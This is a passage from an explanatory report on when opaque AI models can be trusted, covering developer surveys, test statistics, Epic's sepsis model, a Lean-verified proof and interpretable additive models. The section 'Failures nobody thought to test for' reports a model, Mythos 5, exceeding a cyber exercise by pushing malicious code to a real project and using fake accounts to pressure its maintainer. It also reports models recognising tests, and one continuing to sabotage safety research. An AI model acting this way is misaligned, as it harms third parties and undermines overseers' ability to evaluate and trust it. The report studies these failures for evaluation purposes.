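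| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that begin with "I trust it" and reports that more than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The two figures are not comparable because the answer choices changed. In 2025 respondents chose a level of trust or distrust in the accuracy of AI tools, while in 2026 most of the answers described conditions under which they would trust the output. A developer who considers AI tools inaccurate and checks everything could have answered "distrust" in 2025 and "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" in 2026 without changing their mind. The 2026 figure falls from 87% to 23% if it includes only respondents who trust AI for many tasks.

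The 31% is also doubtful. Stack Overflow reported trust in 2025 as 33% in its survey results and 29% in *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). In 2024, 31% of developers *distrusted* AI output, so someone may have copied the wrong number. Answers to a more comparable question, about whether developers view AI tools favourably, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026. The positive share went from 60% to 62%, and the negative share from 20% to almost 22%. Trust may have risen, but these surveys are poor evidence of a large rise.

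Survey results suggest that people can use a tool heavily while trusting it only under certain conditions. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so daily. The condition for trust that respondents chose most often was being able to check the output easily. In a separate question, 93% said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources. Citations give a reader something to check but do not reveal how the model produced the answer.

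None of the answers to the trust question mentioned explanations, so this does not prove that developers prefer checks to explanations. In 2025, 61% of respondents said that even if AI could do most coding, they would still ask another person for help because they want to fully understand their code. But programmers can understand code by reading and running it, without knowing anything about the internal calculations of the model that wrote it. A doctor who receives only a risk score from a model has much less to check.

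Checking a model's work also takes time. Waters reports that 66% of developers in 2025 had trouble with AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. If a program works on the first few tries instead of crashing at once, its mistake can go unnoticed until much later. If finding the mistake takes longer than writing the code would have, a developer has little reason to use the model for that task, even if it is usually right.

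Stack Overflow's respondents are not a random sample of programmers. They choose to take part, and frequent users of the website are more likely to see the survey, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). In 2026, fewer than half of the 30,903 participants answered the trust question. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells human-verified programming knowledge to companies that want more trustworthy AI. The *Solidity Developer Survey 2025*, which covers users of the Solidity programming language, found that 88% of 1,095 respondents used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output. This mix of use and distrust is similar to Stack Overflow's, but those respondents also chose to take part, so it is only modest support for Stack Overflow's results.

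In 2026, 67% of developers who used AI in their work used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. This gap is consistent with people relying on AI where they can catch its mistakes. A programmer can test familiar code and throw it away, while a bad change to a production system may affect customers before anyone has looked at it. However, the gap does not measure distrust directly, because many programmers never run production systems and some employers restrict what AI agents may do there.

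## Testing the model and checking its outputs

Engineers who cannot explain a model can still find out how it behaves. They can test it before deployment or check each answer before anyone acts on it.

### From held-out data to a silent trial

Most teams begin by testing the model on held-out data. This exposes a model that has memorised its training cases, because such a model does badly on new ones, but it does not expose confounding or shortcuts.

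Breaking results down by subgroup can show failures that an average hides. If a model is right for 97% of a large group and 77% of a group one-ninth the size, it is still right 95% of the time overall. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity at four US health systems. It found no group for which the model did much better or worse than expected from the group's rate of sepsis. But results for small groups are imprecise, and at one of the four systems only 30 Asian patients had sepsis. If a model caught 18 of 30 such patients, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

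A subgroup test also inherits any confounding in the records, so the Pittsburgh network would presumably have passed a test on asthmatics alone.

External validation tests the model on data from a place or time not used to build it. It catches shortcuts that work only at the original site but misses those that work everywhere, such as relying on chest tubes to identify collapsed lungs in X-rays. A good result at one new hospital also does not guarantee a good result at another.

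Engineers can also invent cases that are missing from the data. They might change a detail that should not matter, such as the spelling of a request, and see whether the answer changes, or change one that should matter, such as a patient's blood pressure, and see whether the predicted risk moves in the right direction. They can also enter extreme values, or leave values out, to see whether the model gives a confident answer when it has no basis for one. These tests can cover cases too rare to appear in any sample, but somebody has to think of each change and know what the right response would be. Invented cases can also be so unrealistic that a failure on them hardly matters.

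In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases but nobody sees or acts on its output. This reveals problems that tidy historical records hide, such as laboratory results that arrive too late for the model to use, and shows how many alerts staff would have to handle each day. It cannot show what happens once people follow the model. The Pittsburgh network would probably have passed a silent trial too, because asthmatics would still have received intensive care. To find out whether a model helps patients, a hospital has to let some doctors use it and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients, ideally in a randomised trial with safeguards for patients.

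### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a model gets through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials the upper bound is 0.1%, so the results are compatible with about 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may be much lower, but 3,000 trials are too few to establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take three million clean trials. A single failure in 3,000 trials would raise the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

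The bound holds only if the trials are independent. An engineer who runs an agent 100 times on each of 30 tasks has 3,000 results, but if failures depend mainly on the task, the evidence is closer to that from 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%.

The calculation also assumes that inputs in use resemble the test cases. Imagine that a model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up 1 in 10,000 test cases but 1 in 100 cases in use. There is a 74% chance that 3,000 test cases include none of these inputs. The engineer would then calculate an upper bound of 1,000 failures per million, but the model would fail 10,000 times per million in use. More trials of the same kind would eventually reveal the fault but would still underestimate how often it occurs in use.

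### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, a form simple enough to read, but it was proprietary. Hospitals commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, according to Wong, Currey and colleagues.

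*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts for 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had the condition. It also added little to what doctors already knew, identifying only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

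In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), researcher Karandeep Singh explains the gap. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and hospitals bill differently. It had also counted sepsis as starting when a doctor intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by picking up signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, and this model's inputs included antibiotics. The Michigan team therefore excluded scores that came after a doctor had intervened.

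Epic disputed the findings. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, the company said that the researchers had not calibrated the model for their own patients, had defined sepsis differently and had not mentioned two other studies of the model. The definitions did differ, and Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. The complaint about calibration is weaker, because if calibrating only rescales the scores, patients stay in the same order and the AUC does not change. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have raised the AUC.

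Results from other hospitals supported the Michigan team's findings. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies and found an average AUC of 0.65. Differences beyond chance accounted for 99.7% of the variation between sites, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any one hospital.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in August 2022 and changed its definition of sepsis to match the international one. The Michigan study may not have prompted the update. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports Epic's statement that it began work in February 2021, some months before the study appeared. The new version is harder to interpret than the old one because it combines many decision trees. Each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients.

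Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, which had each already adjusted the model to their own patients. To compare the sites, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
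| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, but a hospital could not safely copy another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The last row also matters because the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without a blood count from the AUCs. Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if the patient has no blood count yet.

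The old version ran silently during this study, but the new one was already sending alerts, which may have made it look more accurate than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would help the prediction count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that recorded sepsis rates did not change after the switch. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. They did not measure whether the model saved lives.

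External validation showed that the old version performed poorly, but only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Whether testing is enough

None of these tests required anyone to understand how the sepsis model worked. Some researchers conclude that good testing can justify trust without an explanation, and their best example comes from medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and were justified because they had evidence that it worked. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, makes the same argument in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?*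 (2021). He says doctors do not fully know how most of the 4,900 drugs they routinely prescribe work, but randomised trials have convinced them that the drugs help.

Shah adds that an explanation can make people distrust a good model. One model predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. A visit does not cause death, so a clinician might dismiss the prediction, but staff could still use it to decide when to call the family. But he thinks the law should require a causal explanation when a model automatically refuses people loans, bail or housing.

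*In defense of the black box* (2019), by the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm, argues that opaque models are worth using where a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one, or where they give the best results available.

The most systematic version of the argument comes from Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*. Like Jacovi and colleagues, he thinks of trust as the expectation that a model will keep a particular contract. A contract specifies the tasks, the kinds of data and what counts as success. The question is then how likely the model is to succeed, given the evidence B about its behaviour:

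P(the model keeps the contract | B)

Shen calls each piece of evidence a behaviour certificate. A certificate might be a test on unfamiliar data or a mathematical proof about what a type of model can do. He argues that being able to run a model at will, on any input, is both necessary and sufficient for trust, while interpretability is neither. People already trust many devices this way. Patients with a new pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop as the device proves reliable.

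The Epic model supports half of this argument. It is a logistic regression, which is about as readable as a model can be, but a hospital could not have learned from its weights how many sepsis patients it would miss, and somebody had to run it on patients to find out.

Whether running a model is enough depends on how well people can specify the contract and whether they have suitable data. Shen distinguishes contracts that engineers can test directly, because they have plenty of cases like those the model will handle in use, from contracts where they have to infer the model's behaviour from other evidence. He accepts that interpretability can require less data than testing, and that it works better when people cannot say exactly what they want from a model. The Pittsburgh team had this difficulty, because it could run its network as often as it liked but did not know what else to test for.

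The comparison with medicines also sets a higher standard than most models meet. A drug trial gives the drug to some patients and compares their health with that of patients who did not get it. The equivalent for a risk model is a trial of doctors using it. Testing how well the model predicts is a lower standard, and the asthma case showed that a model can meet it and still harm patients. London's argument is therefore a good defence of a model that has passed a trial of its actual use, but not of one that has only a high AUC.

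### Failures nobody thought to test for

Testers can only prepare for failures they can imagine, and agents can fail in very many ways. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran into this problem in July 2026 while testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, called a flag, from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off.

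Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

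AISI had not expected behaviour this severe. According to Cyber Daily, the institute had misconfigured the tasks, leaving them with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. It also had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. AISI had set out to measure hacking skill and discovered the fault by accident, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

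Testing is also difficult because a model may recognise a test and behave differently as a result. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, when the people were real.

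In the experiments, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. This counts against the argument that a model which attacks people it believes to be imaginary might be harmless elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model says it thinks the situation is simulated.

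The opposite mistake is to credit a model with good behaviour it shows only in tests. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the recreated exercise, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, as could the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Both explanations fit the test result, but if the models behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated, they may behave worse in use.

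Test recognition also weakens the rule of three. Suppose a model recognises 80% of 3,000 tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 600 tests are evidence of how it behaves when it treats a task as real, so the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 5,000 failures in a million uses. In practice nobody knows what share of tests a model recognises, because it can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

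AISI similarly asks readers to interpret its own results cautiously, because models increasingly recognise when they are being evaluated and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour. In its tests of whether models would continue an attempt to sabotage safety research, Mythos Preview, an earlier model from Anthropic, actively did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, never did.

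These replies weaken the evidence from a test that finds no fault, especially when the model can distinguish tests from real work. A test that finds a fault is still strong evidence, whether or not the model identified it as a test.

### Checking the answer instead of the model

For some tasks, people can check a model's output instead of judging the model itself. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct.

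Nobody had to trust Claude or understand the proof to reach this conclusion. Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now* that, at least in theory, once a theorem is stated correctly, "only its existence matters" for the proof. If a model produces a thousand faulty proofs and one valid one, a sound checker rejects the thousand, so they waste only computing time.

People still have to trust the statement and the checker. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how a statement can go wrong, using Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean uses the type of natural numbers, which in Lean includes zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, yet Lean accepts it as well-formed. A false statement like this has no proof, but a statement can also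 be true and differ from the one a reader has in mind. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that did not state the paper's main theorem.

The Lean and Mathlib communities checked four things about the Riemann proof:

1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
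2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check guards against faults in Lean itself. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes AI agents as very effective at finding flaws in software, including Lean's own proof checker. De Moura, who created Lean, published two reports on such flaws in August 2026. Lean now comes with additional checkers, including one with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem if standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote this checker and the proof under close human supervision, and Lean's official checker verified the proof. A flaw in the official checker could therefore undermine that verification,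 but a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past all the checkers, including those other people wrote independently.

People have excellent reason to believe the resulting proof but do not yet understand it. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks found no errors in any of the 175,187 files. He has also been using AI to help write a guide for human readers. The draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. Mathematicians want an explanation because it may lead to new ideas, but they do not need one to know that the theorem is true.

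The same approach works for some properties of software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the team automatically converted these tests into formal statements that the program would not fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes, which Claude then had to prove. The proofs were written for Rocq, another proof checker, and came to about 180 million lines.

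The rule of three does not apply to a proof of this kind, because the proof covers every possible input. A 64-megabyte file contains more than 500 million bits, so there are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, and no series of tests could cover a noticeable fraction of them. While trying to construct the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs could cause the library to write past the end of a block of memory.

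But a proof guarantees only the statement proved. These proofs rule out memory errors in test programs built from the libraries for one family of processors. A library could have such a proof and still return the wrong answer. Proving that it returns the right answer requires a precise description of that answer, which exists for some software. For example, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, matches the format's published specification.

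Most decisions in this report have no such description. A program cannot prove from a patient's records that the patient will be safe at home. Doctors find out only after they send the patient home, and if they admit the patient, they never find out. People can still check some outputs by hand, as when a nurse examines a patient after a sepsis alert, but this catches only false alarms. Epic's model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis at Michigan, and those patients had no alert to prompt a check.

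Even a perfect check of an agent's answer can miss what matters most. In AISI's exercise, a program could have checked instantly whether Mythos 5 had returned the right flag, but that check would not have detected the malicious code or the fake accounts.

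## Replacing the opaque model with a simpler one

If testing cannot rule out hidden faults, an engineer can look for a readable model that predicts nearly as well as the opaque one. Logistic regression, the Pittsburgh team's main readable option, cannot represent a risk that stays flat until age 50 and then climbs, unless someone first divides age into ranges by hand. Newer readable models can learn such patterns from the data.

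### How an additive model works

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight with a curve. To score a patient's age, it reads a value off the age curve, and it adds up the values from all the curves. A version called GA2M also includes terms for selected pairs of inputs whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for the pneumonia data is the probability of death p. The function g converts it to a scale on which scores can be added, usually the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a grid of scores for two inputs, which people can view as a heat map. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms.

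Caruana and colleagues build the curves from many small decision trees. Each tree uses only one input and corrects some of the error that earlier trees left, so all the trees for age add up to a single age curve. The program then ranks every pair of inputs by how well it explains the remaining error and adds the best few, using data held back from this step to decide how many. The team repeats the fitting on random resamples of the patients and averages the results. The variation between fits shows how uncertain each part of a curve is. Finally, they shift every curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, which makes a positive score mean higher risk than average.

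The scores for one invented patient might look like this:

| Term | Patient's value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | −2.10 |
| Age | 86 | +0.35 |
| Breathing rate | 40 a minute | +0.40 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 45 | +0.50 |
| Asthma | Yes | −0.30 |
| Age and breathing rate together | 86 and 40 | +0.05 |
| All other terms | | 0.00 |
| Total | | −1.10 |

The predicted risk of death is 1 / (1 + e^1.10), or 25%. A doctor who reads the table can see that the asthma score lowers the risk and can object to it. The team can then change that score without changing anything else in the model. If they set it to zero, the total becomes −0.80 and the risk 31%. If they decide that asthma should raise the risk and set the score to +0.30, the risk becomes 38%.

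### The pneumonia data, twenty years later

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues fitted these models to the larger pneumonia dataset, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, using the same training and test patients as in the 1990s. They also used the models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, with a dataset of 195,901 training patients and 3,956 inputs.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
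|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (averages many decision trees) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The GA2M did best on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission. The pneumonia differences are small. With roughly 470 deaths among the 4,352 test patients, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01, although comparisons between models on the same patients are somewhat more precise.

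The results do not include a neural network, which the Pittsburgh team had rejected. The old network's reported lead of about 0.02 over logistic regression would put it near 0.86, level with the GA2M, but this is an estimate, not a direct comparison.

Like the older models, the GA2M had learned that asthma lowers risk. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause as for asthma. They proposed investigating and, if they were right, removing or redrawing those two curves as well.

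The heart-rate curve had a different problem. The recorded rate was zero for 91% of patients, meaning that staff had either not measured it or assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If a hospital entered a healthy pulse of 80, the model would therefore score it without data from any patient with a similar recorded rate. Testing could not have caught this, because staff had coded the patients in the test set the same way.

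Retraining the model without asthma would let the curves for related findings, such as wheezing, absorb part of asthma's effect. Deleting the asthma curve from the trained model avoids this because the other curves don't change. But the wheezing curve may already include some of that effect, so whoever edits the model also has to check the related curves.

### The case for always trying a readable model

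Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks the Pittsburgh team's choice should be the norm. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that engineers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. She calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. Her claim mainly concerns data in which each input already means something, such as age or the number of past arrests.

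Cynthia Rudin argues that people improve a model by understanding it. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results let the team correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions, which improved the predictions much more than switching algorithms did.

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. She compares it with three rules that a program called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS and the three rules made errors at similar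 rates.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If a rule-learning algorithm adds a penalty of λ = 0.01 for each rule, it accepts an extra rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Short models also tend to need fewer entries, which leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

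COMPAS is a weak test of machine learning, however, because, as Rudin notes, experts designed it by hand and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. It shows that a secret model can have no advantage over a simple public one. A credit-scoring contest that the company FICO ran in 2018 is better evidence. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicts loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the contest data.

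Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. She uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is close to the best anyone has achieved. Because data are limited, this set may contain many models that make different predictions. If it is large and varied, simple functions can probably approximate some of its members, so an accurate simple model is likely to exist. Rudin points out that random forests and neural networks often perform about equally well on the same data, although they work very differently, which suggests that such sets are often large.

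This argument is about what is likely, and it depends on the set being large. If only complicated models predict well, the set will not contain a simple one. Even when a simple model exists, finding it can take a great deal of computing. Rudin also relies on many models tying on a test, which D'Amour and colleagues saw as a danger because models that tie can behave differently in use. A simple model from the set may be wrong too, as logistic regression was about asthma. But with simple models, people can use what they know about the world to choose between those that the data cannot separate.

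Rudin considers two possible rules for high-stakes decisions. The stricter rule would forbid a black box wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The milder one would make organisations that introduce a black box report how well interpretable models did on the same task. This would at least make companies try interpretable models, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) claims that most people who use machine learning do not try them. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more expert time and that companies earn less from a formula anyone can copy.

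### How much accuracy a readable model costs

Larger comparisons since then show that using a simpler model does reduce accuracy, but often only modestly. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, all of them tables with a row for each case and a column for each input. One of the models was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used implementation of the GA2M.

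They rated the models with Elo, the chess rating system, in which a model with a 400-point lead wins about ten comparisons out of eleven. They also measured how much error would fall, on average, if engineers switched from each model to the best one for each dataset.

| Model | Elo rating | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 | 8.3% |
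| EBM | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 21.0% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

All the models except the random forest combine several tuned versions, so they are harder to interpret than a single model. A single tuned EBM scored 1236.

Based on the ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM in about 80% of comparisons, but the ratings don't measure the margin of each win. If an EBM had an AUC of 0.85, cutting its error by 14.4% would raise the AUC to about 0.87. Measured by error, the EBM also closes about two-thirds of the gap between linear models and RealMLP. Poor results from logistic regression are therefore not enough reason to reject readable models without testing an EBM.

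The gap has probably widened since, because of tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial. Such a network takes in the labelled cases for a new task and the cases to predict, then makes its predictions without further training. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced one with 220 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. This network is rated 1866 on the TabArena datasets, against 1404 for LightGBM, so it should win about 93% of comparisons between the two. The published results leave out the EBM, and ratings from different years cannot be compared because the competing models changed. But since LightGBM clearly beat the EBM in 2025, the new networks very probably beat it by more.

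A model that ranks well on TabArena may not rank well at a new hospital, because TabArena uses only datasets for which a random split into training and test cases is appropriate. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, also tests models on later periods and on groups missing from the training data. Prior Labs reports that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still do best on those tests and on very large tables, although TabPFN-3.5 comes closer to them than its predecessors did. Both kinds of network are opaque, so this result does not favor readable models.

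How much accuracy a readable model gives up also varies from one dataset to the next. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested a new readable model called CALM on 24 datasets and counted a difference only if it exceeded the variation between repeated runs. CALM beat an ordinary GAM on 11 datasets and tied on 13. An EBM with pairwise terms beat CALM on 11, tied on 12 and lost on one. So on many datasets the extra complexity made no clear difference.

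No single interpretable method is always the best choice. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a mathematical formula, usually performed best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, which include most of the medical examples so far, no method led consistently, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which would do best. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple model, moving to a GAM and then to more complex models, and measuring the gain at each step, so that the engineer knows how much an opaque model would add on the data at hand.

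An opaque model's extra accuracy may not be worth having if the model also has hidden faults. Suppose a readable model makes 100 fatal errors per 10,000 test patients and an opaque one makes 86. In the earlier invented example, sending asthmatics home caused 150 extra deaths per 1,000. If the opaque model had that fault and the team had removed it from the readable one, about 93 asthmatics among 10,000 patients would cancel the opaque model's advantage. Without such a fault, choosing the readable model would result in 14 more deaths. Rudin's position is strongest where the difference in accuracy is small and confounding is likely, which is often the case with hospital records.

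### Where readable models run into trouble

Images and language are the hardest cases for Rudin's position. A curve showing how risk changes with the brightness of one pixel would be meaningless. For images, she proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, it might match the head and throat to those of a known clay-coloured sparrow. It then adds up the weighted similarities for each species. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they are based on.

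A model that compares its input with examples lets people see which examples led to the answer, and the comparisons are part of the calculation. But a deep network still determines what counts as similar. In an X-ray, it might match two patches because both show a lung abnormality or because both came from the same scanner. For open-ended language tasks, no readable model performs nearly as well as large language models.

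A simple model's formula shows exactly how it calculates, but correlated inputs can make the formula misleading about the disease, even with ordinary tabular data. If two findings always occur together, the model can score them +0.6 and 0, +0.3 each, or +1.0 and −0.4. The predictions are identical, but the last pair of scores makes the second finding look protective. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input can change the curves for others, so people should not read a curve as cause and effect.

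A model can also be too large to read as a whole, even if each part is readable. The readmission model had 4,456 terms. At one minute per term, checking them all would take about 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms by how much they affect one patient, since usually fewer than 100 matter. This can explain a single prediction well, but it is less helpful for finding unsuspected faults, because a dangerous term may matter only for patients whose records nobody examines.

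Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that individual terms can be unreadable too. The pairwise terms that EBMs and similar models learn often have irregular contours and sudden jumps, so an expert cannot compare them with what is known about the subject. Koike instead forces every pairwise term into one smooth, simple shape. On six datasets, the resulting model was about as accurate as standard GAMs and nearly as accurate as GA2Ms. Koike still finds a trade-off between accuracy and the number of terms a person has to inspect.

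### Whether people notice a readable model's mistakes

All these arguments depend on people noticing when a model goes wrong if they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its prediction. The model used either two inputs or eight, but everyone saw the same apartments and, almost always, the same predictions.

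People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have done better if they had, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who saw the formula should have been able to spot the error.

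| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Correcting the price of that apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with the formula visible |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse with the formula visible |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse with the formula visible; no significant difference with the warning |

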